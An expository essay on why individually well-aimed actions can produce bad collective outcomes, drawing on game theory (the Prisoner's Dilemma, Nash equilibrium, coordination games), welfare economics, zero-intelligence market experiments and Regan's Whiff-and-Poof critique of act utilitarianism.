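# Why well-aimed individual action need not produce a good collective order

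## Aims, results and equilibrium

Moral philosophers have long asked how the aims of individuals relate to the results they produce together. Since the 1950s this has also been a question in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. People usually act for ends they think good: they look after themselves, help others, or do what they believe morality requires. Here, an action is well-aimed if the agent chooses it because they believe it serves an end they take to be good, and a collective order is the lasting pattern of behaviour that many people's choices produce together. A collective order can be bad by the standards of everyone who takes part in it and still last. *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a CORE Econ textbook chapter, includes some everyday examples. Commuters who drive alone to work add to the traffic jam that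 delays them all. Patients who take antibiotics for minor illnesses may recover sooner, but they help to breed resistant bacteria that do much more harm to many other people.

### Acting for something good

The idea that action aims at the good goes back at least to Plato's early dialogues, and philosophers now call it the guise of the good. Raz's essay *On The Guise of the Good* opens with Aristotle's wording, "Every action and pursuit is thought to aim at some good." *Guise of the Good* (Tenenbaum 2013) sets out the broad form of the thesis, which is that if an agent desires or pursues something, the agent in some way thinks it is good. The main argument for the thesis concerns what it takes to make sense of an action. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who wants a saucer of mud for no particular purpose and can name no respect in which having it would be desirable. Most hearers will conclude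 that they have not yet understood the person.

A burglar who wants the money satisfies this thesis, because "good" here does not mean morally good. The thesis still has many critics. Gary Watson described a squash player who feels the urge to smash his racket against the opponent who is beating him but sees no value in it. Another apparent counterexample is Augustine's confession that he stole pears because stealing them was forbidden. Defenders reply that a desire is more like an appearance than a belief. On this view, hitting the opponent looks good for a moment, much as two lines in an optical illusion look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Tenenbaum doubts that examples will settle the matter. The question about collective results requires only the weaker claim that people ordinarily see some good in what they do.

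A world of agents who each aim at some good need not be good, or even tend that way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Russell Hardin finds the opposite inference in the opening sentence of Aristotle's *Politics*, which says that every community exists for the sake of some good, because everyone does everything for the sake of what he takes to be good. Hardin is willing to grant the claim about individuals, but inferring the claim about communities from it commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of supposing that what is true of the members must be true of the group. He thinks an actual city-state is most likely in large part a product of unintended consequences. Selfish aims need not produce bad results either. Adam Smith's sellers intend only their own gain, but competition between them serves their customers.

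An action that aims at some good can fail to produce a good result for several reasons. The agent may be wrong about what is good or about how to bring it about. The agent may also correctly identify a good that benefits only the agent and harms someone else. Even when nobody is mistaken or selfish, an action's result depends on what other people do at the same time.

### Intended, expected and actual good

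The good an agent intends can differ from both the good she could reasonably expect and the good that results. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman describes a physician, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can give him one of three drugs. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that B would be best, and the evidence available to her, which she has not fully used, indicates C. If she prescribes B, her action is well-aimed because she chooses it for the sake of John's recovery. Yet she could reasonably have expected more good from C, and A would have done more good.

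Zimmerman asks which drug Jill ought to give, and he insists that she needs a single answer. Telling her that she ought objectively to give A, subjectively B and prospectively C would not help her decide. His question is about obligation, whereas an inquiry into collective orders has to consider all three goods. The good that people intend explains why they act as they do, and the good they could have expected bears on whether to blame them, but the order they live in consists of actual results.

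Intentions, reasonable expectations and results can differ even when nobody is careless. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident that kills the teenager. Alice meant well and reasonably expected the ticket to help. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, say that she acted wrongly but blamelessly. Others judge by what an agent could foresee and say that she did nothing wrong. In a second pair of cases, Bob feeds his children rotten meat because he has not noticed the rot, though he easily could have. His wife Carol notices it but serves the meat anyway because she does not want to buy more, hoping that nobody will fall ill. The children fall ill in both cases, though neither parent intended it.

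Carol's case also shows the difference between unintended and unanticipated consequences, which ordinary usage blurs. A consequence is unintended if the agent did not aim at it, and unanticipated if the agent did not foresee it. Nobody can intend what they do not foresee, so every unanticipated consequence is unintended, but some unintended consequences are anticipated. Doctors who prescribe a drug with known side effects, for example, foresee those effects and do not want them, but accept them for the sake of the treatment. The sociologist Robert Merton, who made unanticipated consequences a subject of study in 1936, traced them to sources such as ignorance and error, neither of which explains what these doctors do.

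The distinction matters for collective orders because "unintended" can suggest that people did not foresee the result. Sometimes they did not, and the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) observes in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* that people do not always notice how far each of them is part of the problem that the others face. But a commuter who has sat in the same jam every morning for ten years expects it, and more information about congestion will not shorten the queue. When people foresee a bad result and still produce it, the explanation must be something other than ignorance.

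### Whose good, and what makes an order good

An agent may take the good to be their own good, other people's good, or a moral duty. Acting for other people's good is altruism, which CORE Econ defines as the willingness to bear a cost to benefit somebody else. Duty is a separate aim because it can conflict with both of the others. W. D. Ross argued this against utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they produce. If breaking a promise would create only slightly more happiness than keeping it, the utilitarian must break it, and Ross thought that plainly wrong. Someone who keeps the promise out of duty has a good aim, but is not aiming to do the most good.

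Orders, too, can be good in more than one sense. By the most cautious standard, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, one pattern is Pareto-better than another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. This standard doesn't allow one person's gain to offset another's loss, so it often can't rank two patterns. A less cautious standard ranks patterns by the total of everyone's good. It can rank any two patterns, if it makes sense to add one person's good to another's, but it ignores who gets what. Egalitarians object that a world where most people are destitute and a few are enormously rich could contain a slightly larger total than a world where everyone has nearly the same, and that the more equal world would still be better. Fairness is therefore a separate standard. Some philosophers build it into the value of outcomes, for instance by giving extra weight to the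 good of people who are worse off.

The objection to an order that is hardest to dismiss is that another feasible order is Pareto-better. People can agree with this objection without accepting a contested theory of justice, because each person can judge the two orders by their own interests or values.

Stability is a different property from all of these. An order is stable if each person, taking everyone else's behaviour as given, has no reason to change their own. Judging whether an order is good means comparing whole patterns of behaviour, in which many people may act differently at once. The two tests need not agree. Schelling wanted to remove any suggestion of approval from economists' use of "equilibrium". He pointed out that a hanged man is in equilibrium once the body stops swinging, but "nobody is going to insist that the man is all right".

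### Best reply and Nash equilibrium

Game theory gives this notion of stability an exact form. A best reply is the choice that serves an agent's aim best, given what everyone else does. A Nash equilibrium is a pattern in which everyone's choice is a best reply, so that nobody gains by changing alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined it for any number of players. In modern notation, let *s* be a list of strategies, one for each player, and let *u*ᵢ(*s*) be the payoff to player *i*. Then *s* is an equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *t* open to that player,

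*u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s* with *t* in place of *i*'s own strategy).

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose among their options at random. The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is good.

The standard example of a bad equilibrium is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for a bank robbery and put them in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by confessing. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences. The following payoffs fit the story, with Tanya's listed first and higher numbers being better.

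| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Tanya defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore her best reply whatever he does, and the same reasoning holds for him. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

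Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either gains 2 by switching to defection. If only one defects, the cooperator gains 1 by switching. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is also the only outcome that is Pareto-dominated by another.

The same table shows that different standards of a good order can rank outcomes differently. Mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6, and splits it equally. A lone defection yields a total of 5, compared with 2 for mutual defection, but it is not Pareto-better because the cooperator gets 0 instead of 1. It is also the least equal outcome. Taking turns exploiting each other would bring each player 2.5 on average, less than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation.

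Tanya and Cinque care mainly about their own freedom, but the result does not depend on that. The payoffs measure how well each outcome serves a player's aim, whatever the aim is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general lesson that people who rationally pursue any goals may all have less success than if they had not done so. If two devoted parents replace the prisoners, and the numbers stand for the good of each one's child, neither parent is selfish, yet both children get 1. The result does not depend on ignorance either. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is better, and if they know the whole table they can predict the outcome exactly, though neither intends it.

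People do not necessarily play the equilibrium of a game. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times to see whether they would learn to reach the equilibrium, which was constant defection. The players did not settle into it. Commenting on a draft of the report, Nash replied that this left open what would be rational in a game that people play only once.

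### Bad equilibria without a conflict of interest

A bad order can persist without the temptation to exploit others' cooperation that each player faces in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Microeconomics*, Samuel Bowles reports a conversation with a sharecropper in Palanpur, an Indian village where farmers sow their winter crops several weeks after the date that would give the largest harvest. The farmers know this, but birds would quickly eat the seed on any lone early plot, so nobody is willing to go first. When Bowles asked whether a large group had ever agreed to sow early on the same day, the man answered that if they knew how to do that, they would not be poor.

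This is a coordination game, an interaction with several equilibria in which each person's best choice depends on matching or fitting what others do. Suppose two farmers each get 3 if both sow early, a farmer who sows early alone gets 0, and sowing late always brings 1. Each farmer's best reply is to sow when the other does, so both patterns are equilibria, though both farmers prefer early sowing. They stay in the worse pattern because of what they expect of each other. Sowing early is the better choice here only for a farmer who thinks the chance that the other will join in is more than one in three, and a long custom of late sowing gives little reason to think so. Kinder motives need not help, as philosophers show with a similar case in which both agents, Whiff and Poof, want only the best total result.

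Real people get stuck in this way, some more often than others. Ideas for India, an outlet for research on Indian economics and policy, reports on an experiment in which pairs of men played an investment game of this type over ten periods. In the last period, 80% of the low-caste pairs were cooperating, against fewer than half of the high-caste pairs. In some of the remaining high-caste pairs, the two men failed to match each other's choices, while others had settled into the inefficient equilibrium, in which both make the smaller investment.

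### Five views

Philosophers and social scientists have taken five broad views of the gap between good aims and good orders. The first is that good aims do add up to a good order, so a bad order is evidence that somebody in it has failed to do what they ought. The second is that the outcome depends on the structure of the interaction, since the same aims produce a good order under one set of payoffs and a bad one under another. The third is that people go wrong together because they cannot foresee the combined effect of their actions, or cannot find out what others know and intend. The fourth is that the fault lies in people's preferences, which they may have adapted to what is available, or may profess in public without holding. The fifth is that some orders last because the harm they do makes compliance each person's best reply, and without that harm they would no longer be stable.

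## The view that good aims add up

The best-known argument that good aims add up concerns people who seek only their own good. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith considers owners of capital who invest it wherever it earns them the most. He reasons that a society's revenue is the value of everything its members produce, so an owner who makes his own part as valuable as he can also raises the total. The owner is "led by an invisible hand" to serve a purpose he never had in mind.

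Smith sometimes puts the point very strongly. *The Essential Adam Smith* (Fraser Institute, 2022) quotes him as writing that studying one's own advantage "naturally, or rather necessarily" leads a person to the employment that benefits society most. The fuller extract that Landow reprints on the Victorian Web includes a weaker claim, that people who pursue their own interest "frequently" serve society better than when they really intend to serve it. Similarly, he finds the invisible hand at work in "many other cases", not in all.

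The economist Carl Menger applied the same idea to institutions in 1883. He argued that some institutions that serve the common welfare arise from individuals pursuing their own interests, without any common will to establish them. His main example was money. A trader who cannot find anyone offering what he wants will accept another good that is easier to trade, even if he has no use for it. The more traders do this, the easier that good becomes to trade, until everyone accepts it in payment.

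### The first welfare theorem

Neither Smith nor Menger specified when private and common interests coincide. Twentieth-century economists did so for markets, in the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. A competitive equilibrium consists of a price for every good and a plan for every consumer and firm. At those prices, each consumer has the best bundle of goods they can afford, each firm makes the largest profit it can, and supply matches demand. The theorem assumes that close to any bundle there is another that the consumer would prefer. Given this, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, which means that no feasible allocation is Pareto-better.

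The proof is short. Suppose that some other feasible allocation were better for at least one consumer and worse for none.

- The consumer who does better must be getting a bundle that costs more than they had to spend, or they would have bought it already.
- Every other consumer must be getting a bundle that costs at least what they had to spend. If it cost less, they could have afforded a slightly different bundle that they liked even more, and their equilibrium choice would not have been the best available to them.
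- The new bundles together therefore cost more than all consumers had to spend, which was the value of the goods they started with plus the firms' profits.
- But a feasible allocation can only hand out goods that people started with or that firms can produce, and no production plan is worth more at those prices than the one that maximises profit. So the new bundles cannot cost more than consumers had to spend, which contradicts the previous step.

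The argument works only under demanding conditions. The lecture notes *GE Analysis (2025)* include two of them in the theorem: every relevant good has a market with publicly known prices, and households and firms take prices as given.

Economists call markets complete if people can trade everything they care about, including goods for later delivery and insurance against particular events. Without complete markets, some exchanges that would benefit both sides never take place. For example, a farmer may be unable to buy drought insurance even though a richer neighbour would bear the risk for a fee.

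Price-takers treat prices as given, which is reasonable for anyone who makes up only a small part of the market. A monopolist knows that its output affects the price, so it produces less to charge more. Some customers then go without, even though they would pay more than another unit costs to make.

The proof also assumes no external effects, which are harms or benefits that an action brings to other people other than through prices. The commuters violate this assumption because they delay each other. A driver can be better off because others have left their cars at home, without buying a more expensive bundle of goods, so the first step of the proof fails.

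Finally, buyers and sellers need the same information about what they are trading. If only the sellers of used cars know which cars are faulty, buyers will offer no more than an average car is worth to them. Owners of good cars may then refuse to sell, though an informed buyer would have paid them enough.

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only Pareto efficiency. If one person owns nearly everything at the start, an equilibrium can leave everyone else destitute and still be efficient, since helping them would make the owner worse off. Efficiency also depends on the preferences people have, and the proof holds even if those preferences are distorted.

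The theorem also does not show that a market will reach equilibrium. Textbooks often fill this gap with Léon Walras's account, in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market, and people trade only then. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, objects that real markets rarely work like this. The adjustment can also fail in theory. Herbert Scarf described simple economies in 1960 in which prices never settle, and Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that people can have an incentive to misreport what they would buy and sell.

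### The Principle of Moral Harmony

Moral philosophers have made a similar claim about duty, that if everyone in a group does what they ought to do, the group does as well as it can. Fred Feldman named this the Principle of Moral Harmony in 1980. It implies that a bad collective order is always evidence of individual wrongdoing.

*Doing Wrong with Others* (Baum, 2025) draws on Feldman to trace the idea through several centuries. George Berkeley thought that if everyone always obeyed God's moral laws, those laws would necessarily promote the well-being of mankind as far as human action can. Jeremy Bentham made the same kind of claim for his principle of utility, which approves of actions according to their tendency to increase happiness. He called it "but tautology" that the more consistently people follow the principle, the better humankind must do. Feldman also found versions of the idea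 in Kurt Baier, Hector-Neri Castañeda and J. L. Mackie, and in Stephen Toulmin, who thought the function of ethics was to make everyone's aims as compatible as possible.

The idea has also appealed to philosophers who were not utilitarians. C. D. Broad used it in 1916 to criticise people who refuse to make a necessary sacrifice. Suppose a great good depends on enough people doing something unpleasant, and one man refuses simply because he dislikes it. If that is a good enough reason for him, it is good enough for everybody else who dislikes it, so they would all be right to refuse and the good would be lost. Broad thought that a set of right actions could not have a result foreseeably worse than if people had acted differently, so he concluded that the man's dislike could not justify his refusal. He assumed harmony here rather than arguing for it.

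These philosophers did not all hold the same principle. Berkeley's principle concerns rules, and a lawgiver can choose rules for the effects they would have if everyone obeyed them. Harmony is harder to show for act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other available act would have better consequences. The consequences of one person's act depend on what other people in fact do, whether or not they follow the same theory.

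Many nevertheless thought that harmony was a special strength of act utilitarianism. Feldman reconstructs their reasoning in *The principle of moral harmony (1997)*. If every member of a group does the act with the best consequences, it seems obvious that the group will get the best consequences it can. No other moral theory seems able to guarantee this, so anyone who thinks the point of morality is to benefit society has a reason to be an act utilitarian. Feldman rejects the argument because he thinks the harmony principle is false and that a moral theory neither needs nor could have this sort of justification. He and Donald Regan both gave counterexamples, which depend on the difference between what each person can improve alone and what the group can improve together.

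Some philosophers still want to save as much of the principle as they can. Baum agrees that the inference from each person's best act to the group's best result is too quick, but he regards moral harmony as a basic motive for being a consequentialist at all. He therefore revises the theory to account explicitly for how an act's consequences depend on other agents. He concludes that the revised theory secures harmony in a broad class of cases but cannot do so in another important class.

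The principle also needs some qualification about what people know. Baum discusses Frank Jackson's version of the case of Jill, a physician choosing among three drugs for John's skin complaint. One will very probably relieve the complaint without completely curing it. Of the other two, one will cure him and one will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. It seems right for her to give the first drug, although she knows it is not the best one for him. If so, doing the right thing can rule out the best result even when only one person is acting. Broad's version of the principle allows for this, because he spoke only of results that people can foresee. Felix Pinkert (2015) similarly makes an exception for groups that do badly because they lack information through no fault of their own.

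### When everyone has the same aim

Bentham's "tautology" has some truth in it, and a short proof shows how much. Suppose that all the agents agree on how good each outcome is and that each wants to make the outcome as good as possible. Act utilitarians with the same view of the good would be like this. Every agent's payoff is then the same function, *V*(*s*), of the pattern *s* that their choices make up. Let *s*\* be a pattern with the highest value, which must exist if there are finitely many patterns. If one agent *i* switches to some other strategy *t*, the result is another pattern, and no pattern has a higher value than *s*\*. Therefore

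*V*(*s*\*) ≥ *V*(*s*\* with *t* in place of *i*'s own strategy).

Since this is true for every agent and every alternative, *s*\* is a Nash equilibrium. So when all agents maximise the same function, the pattern of actions that maximises it is always an equilibrium.

This is enough to remove the problem that Tanya and Cinque faced in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both care only about the total payoff, each values mutual cooperation at 6, a lone defection at 5 and mutual defection at 2. Defecting now makes the outcome worse by the defector's own standard, whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

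The proof applies only if the agents share an aim, and unselfish aims are not enough. It does not apply to the two devoted parents, for example, because each is maximising the good of a different child. It does apply to two selfish business partners who split their profits in fixed shares and care only about profit, because whatever raises one partner's income raises the other's.

The proof shows that once people have reached the best pattern, nobody who shares the aim has any reason to leave it, but it doesn't show that they will reach it. Suppose they start from a different pattern and take turns, each changing strategy only if this increases the total. The total rises with every change, so with finitely many patterns the process must eventually stop. But it stops as soon as no one person's change would increase the total, which may still be far below the maximum. Regan's agents Whiff and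 Poof can get stuck in this way.

### A market without aims

An experimental market worked well even when its traders had no aims, which is evidence against the view that good orders depend on good aims. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in the market with programs that made random offers. The idea came from a course on program trading that Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash, where students wanted their trading programs to compete against one of his. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code, and the market worked so well that they spent months looking for a bug.

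Duffy (2004) describes the design in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*. Six buyers and six sellers traded in a double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time. The highest bid and the lowest asking price take priority, and a trade takes place when they meet or cross. Each buyer had a private value for each unit of the good, and each seller had a private cost. In one version, the traders were all programs that picked prices at random between 0 and 200, even if the trade would lose them money. In another, the programs never bid above their value as buyers or asked for less than their cost as sellers. The programs didn't store past prices, learn from them or try to maximize profit. Gode and Sunder also ran the market with human traders.

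Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest total possible. By Duffy's account, the unconstrained programs averaged 78.3%. The programs that could not trade at a loss averaged 98.7%, slightly more than the human traders' 97.6%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motivation or intelligence. On this reading, Smith was right about the result and even understated his case, because markets can do well without the steady pursuit of gain he described.

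Avoiding losses does not explain the result by itself. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example with five buyers, who value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers, whose costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down the list, nobody loses, but the gains total only 5. The best arrangement pairs 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5 and leaves the others out, for a total gain of 15.

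The rules of the double auction push trade towards the better arrangement. A buyer who bids at random between 0 and 10 will bid 5 on average, while one who bids at random between 0 and 2 will average 1. Because higher bids take priority, the buyer who values the unit more will usually get it, though neither is trying to achieve this. Gode and Sunder later used a simplified model to estimate how much particular rules contribute. According to Sunder, expected efficiency can fall to zero if there is no price system and units go to buyers at random. Making bids binding and giving priority to the highest raises the minimum to 75%, and letting sellers make offers as well raises it to 81%.

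Critics have objected that the programs were not as aimless as their name implies. Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a budget constraint, which made it part of the market's rules. But a budget limits buyers to the money they have, and people often have more money than a purchase is worth to them. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that no market could enforce a ban on losses, because its organisers do not know what the goods are worth to each buyer. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore up to the traders, and it is a weak form of self-interest. Tubaro reaches a similar conclusion. The critics are right about this, and Sunder himself now claims only that a "weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient". The figures support that claim. Adding the ban on losses raised efficiency by about 20 percentage points, and replacing the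 constrained programs with people trying to make money raised it no further.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices in the simulations converged. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained programs and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 in a model where traders learn from the offers that others have accepted. Learning seems to matter for stable prices, even if goods can reach the right people without it.

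Human traders have a clearer advantage in other markets. Duffy describes one in which traders could immediately replace every unit they had bought or sold. People still found the equilibrium price, but the programs' prices remained random. The programs also did significantly worse than people in a market where sellers had to pay a large cost to enter without knowing who else would enter. Gode and Sunder's original market was easier. Purchases had no external effects, and all the traders knew exactly what each unit was worth to them.

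Even in a market of the easier kind, a small rule change can greatly affect efficiency. Gode and Sunder's program cancelled all outstanding offers after each trade, so that traders who had not yet traded could make new ones. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, ran simulations with and without this rule, using 200 traders who picked prices at random but never traded at a loss. Average efficiency was 91.0% with the rule and 49.7% without it. The worst run with the rule was better than the best run without it. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that learning greatly improves efficiency when old offers stand, but slightly reduces it when each trade cancels them.

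A defender of harmony can reply that people make the rules too. Duffy thinks it misguided to ask whether efficiency comes from institutions or from people, since people build market institutions and keep changing them. Menger's account of money shows how people looking after only themselves could arrive at a useful institution. But the reply succeeds only if people's aims lead them to good rules fairly reliably, and Menger's example does not establish that. Gode and Sunder adopted the rule about cancelling offers only because it made their double auction simpler to implement.

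## The view that the structure of the interaction decides

Gode and Sunder's market worked well although its traders hardly had aims. Conversely, people with good aims can do badly together even if nobody is selfish, mistaken or weak-willed. On the view that structure decides, the quality of a collective order depends on how the result of each person's action varies with what the others do. The clearest argument for this view comes from moral philosophy and concerns agents whose aims nobody could fault.

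### Whiff and Poof

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagines a world with only two moral agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button and must decide whether to push it, and neither can influence the other's choice. The table gives the overall value of each possible outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

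There is only one number in each cell because Whiff and Poof are act utilitarians with the same aim.

Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff pushed while Poof did not, the total would fall from 6 to 0, so Whiff acts rightly by not pushing. The same is true of Poof. Both have done what act utilitarianism requires, yet the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed. If both push, both also act rightly, because either would reduce the total from 10 to 0 by holding back. If only one pushes, both act wrongly, since either could have raised the total by acting differently.

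This is a Hi-Lo game, a coordination game in which the players agree completely about which equilibrium is better. Allan Gibbard had used an almost identical example in 1965. Either version is a counterexample to the Principle of Moral Harmony. The debate continues in a 2024 collection from the Institute for Futures Studies, which includes a paper by Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen on "moral Hi-Lo cases".

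Regan rules out a hidden mistake by asking what happens when agents satisfy a theory, that is, actually do what it requires. Trying is not enough, and their beliefs make no difference. Even if Whiff and Poof knew the whole table, and each knew that the other was not going to push, this would only confirm that not pushing is right.

The same problem can arise without buttons. The Palanpur farmers would face it if each cared only about the village's total harvest. With the figures used earlier, two farmers who both sow early produce 6 in total, two who both sow late produce 2, and a mixed pair produces 1. If both sow late, neither can raise the total by switching alone. Regan thinks that paying taxes, saving resources in a shortage and keeping off the grass often have this structure.

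### Individual and collective success

Utilitarians have wanted a moral theory that is good for one person to follow, whatever other people do, and also good for everyone to follow. Regan defines these two properties precisely and adds a third that covers the cases in between.

- A theory has *PropAU* if anyone who satisfies it, in any situation, produces the best consequences they can in that situation. The situation includes how other people behave and how they would respond.
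- A theory has *PropCOP* if, when everyone satisfies it all the time, they together produce the best consequences that any pattern of behaviour could produce.
- A theory is *adaptable* if, in any situation, the people who satisfy it together produce the best consequences they can, given the behaviour of those who do not satisfy it.

Act utilitarianism has PropAU by definition, but the Whiff and Poof example shows that it lacks PropCOP. A theory can also have PropCOP but lack PropAU. Suppose a theory requires all agents to do their part in the ideal pattern, whatever anyone else does. If everyone complies, the result is ideal. But if Poof does not push, Whiff must push anyway, and the total is 0. When only some people comply, as in the real world, PropCOP guarantees nothing, and PropAU guarantees only that each person who complies does the best they can alone. Only adaptability guarantees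 that two compliant people in a group of three will do as well as a pair can.

As the earlier proof about agents who share an aim showed, when a group produces the best result it can, no member could improve that result by acting differently, so every member satisfies act utilitarianism. Universal compliance is therefore necessary for the best result, but the case of Whiff and Poof shows that it is not sufficient.

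Regan believes that much of the earlier debate confused these two points. Critics who found cases like Whiff and Poof concluded that act utilitarians sometimes could not achieve the best result. Defenders who saw that act utilitarians could always achieve the best result concluded that they were sure to do so.

Peter Singer suggested repairing the theory by changing how it counts consequences, so that each participant in a joint project gets a share of the credit for what the project achieves. Regan objects with a case in which 60 people are needed to produce a benefit worth 50 units, and each could do 1 unit of good elsewhere. It would be better not to start this project. But suppose that 59 people have joined and will not change their minds. If Jones joins them, his share is 50/60 of a unit, which is less than the 1 unit he could do elsewhere, so the theory implies that he should not join.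 The whole benefit of 50 units is then lost because one person is missing. Sharing credit also doesn't give the theory PropCOP, and it sometimes makes the best group result incompatible with everyone's acting rightly.

### Is it obvious that both should push?

Many people will feel sure that Whiff and Poof would both push. J. L. Mackie defended act utilitarianism along these lines in 1973, with a similar example. He assumed that the agents are rational and have goodwill, that they know this about each other, and that they know what each combination of actions would bring about. He argued that, since they are on the same side, each will choose the action that leads to the best result, "as if their choices were concerted".

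Regan agrees that in some sense it is obvious what they should do, but replies that act utilitarianism does not make it obvious and that Mackie's argument never appeals to the theory. It is obvious that both should push because 10 is better than 6, but that compares two patterns of action, whereas act utilitarianism compares Whiff's two acts while holding Poof's act fixed. If Poof does not in fact push, then Whiff ought not to push, even if Whiff could reasonably have expected something better of Poof. Mackie's agents seem instead to ask what the two of them should do and then play their parts, which economists call team reasoning.

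Defenders have tried to reach the same conclusion by arguments that look more like act utilitarianism, one of which relies on probabilities. If Whiff has no idea what Poof will do, he might treat Poof's two choices as equally likely. Pushing then has an expected value of 5, and not pushing 3. (Pushing has the higher expected value whenever the chance that Poof will push is above three in eight.) Poof can reason the same way, so both will push.

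But this works only with those particular numbers. Regan changes one of them, so that the total is 5 instead of 0 if Whiff alone pushes. If each treats the other as equally likely to push or not, Whiff should still push, since the expected value of pushing is 7.5 and that of not pushing is 3. But for Poof, pushing now has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has one of 5.5. So Whiff pushes, Poof does not, and they end up with 5, which is less than if neither had pushed.

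Another argument relies on symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so whatever is right for one must be right for the other, and the best thing they can both do is push. Regan replies with a different game, in which the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Here symmetry would again lead both to push, but each would then be acting wrongly, since either could raise the total to 4 by not pushing. Both satisfy act utilitarianism only when exactly one pushes, so in this game act utilitarianism does guarantee the best result.

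Whiff and Poof cannot always solve their problem by agreeing to push. People often cannot meet, or meeting is more trouble than it is worth. Even when they can talk easily, an agreement doesn't change the values in the table. If both ignore it, each still does the best he can given what the other does. Mackie and Singer argued that an agreement has to change expectations only slightly, because each agent then has a little more reason to push, the other can foresee this, and the effect grows. Regan points out that agents may already have expectations that pull the other way. If the two faced the same choice once before and neither pushed, the agreement may not outweigh that precedent.

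The difficulty is greater in large groups. Suppose that a dictator will fall if 500 people rise up, but that a smaller revolt would do more harm than good. If nobody rebels and no single rebel would set off the rest, everyone is acting rightly. Jan Narveson thought that act utilitarians would respond to a first rebel's example. Regan shows that this assumes potential rebels want to do what act utilitarianism requires and understand the consequences. They must also know these things about each other, know that the others know them, and so on without end. Even this does not settle what will happen, because what each of them ought to do depends on what the others actually do, and perfect knowledge of the others' motives doesn't reveal that.

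Defenders could assume that every agent is certain to act rightly whatever the others do. If Whiff pushed, Poof would then be certain to push, so Whiff ought to push. The same holds for Poof. But each agent's choice would then determine the other's, and in the example neither can influence the other.

Mackie is probably right about what two sensible people would do if they faced the buttons with nothing else to go on, and the structural view can accept this. If they reach 10, they do so through something besides each person's compliance with act utilitarianism, such as a shared sense of which pattern stands out. People who have long chosen the worse pattern may have no such help.

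### Why doing the right act is not enough

Regan proves that no theory of the traditional kind, act utilitarian or otherwise, can remove the problem. He calls a theory "exclusively act-oriented" if whether an agent satisfies it depends only on which of the available acts the agent does, such as pushing or not pushing, and not on the agent's motives, attempts or way of deciding. Act utilitarianism is of this kind, and so are the usual forms of rule utilitarianism, on which people ought to follow the rules that it would be best for everyone to follow.

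The proof assumes that some exclusively act-oriented theory, *T*, is adaptable, and derives a contradiction. An adaptable theory must have PropCOP, because if everyone satisfies it, adaptability guarantees the best result they can produce together. It must also have PropAU, because when a group produces the best result it can, no member could improve that result by changing only their own action.

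Now suppose that Poof does not push. Since *T* is exclusively act-oriented, some act must be enough for Whiff to satisfy *T*. That act cannot be pushing, because *T* has PropAU and pushing would yield 0 when not pushing would yield 6. So Whiff satisfies *T* by not pushing. By the same reasoning, Poof satisfies *T* by not pushing if Whiff does not push. When neither pushes, both therefore satisfy *T* and the total is 6. But if *T* has PropCOP, the total must be 10 when both satisfy it, so no exclusively act-oriented theory can have both PropAU and PropCOP.

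The proof applies far beyond the two buttons, because it requires only a situation with an inferior equilibrium in which each person's best reply is unique. It also explains why better methods of deciding do not help by themselves. Even if act utilitarians had an infallible procedure for identifying the right act, Whiff and Poof could both use it, both get the correct answer "do not push", and still end up with 6.

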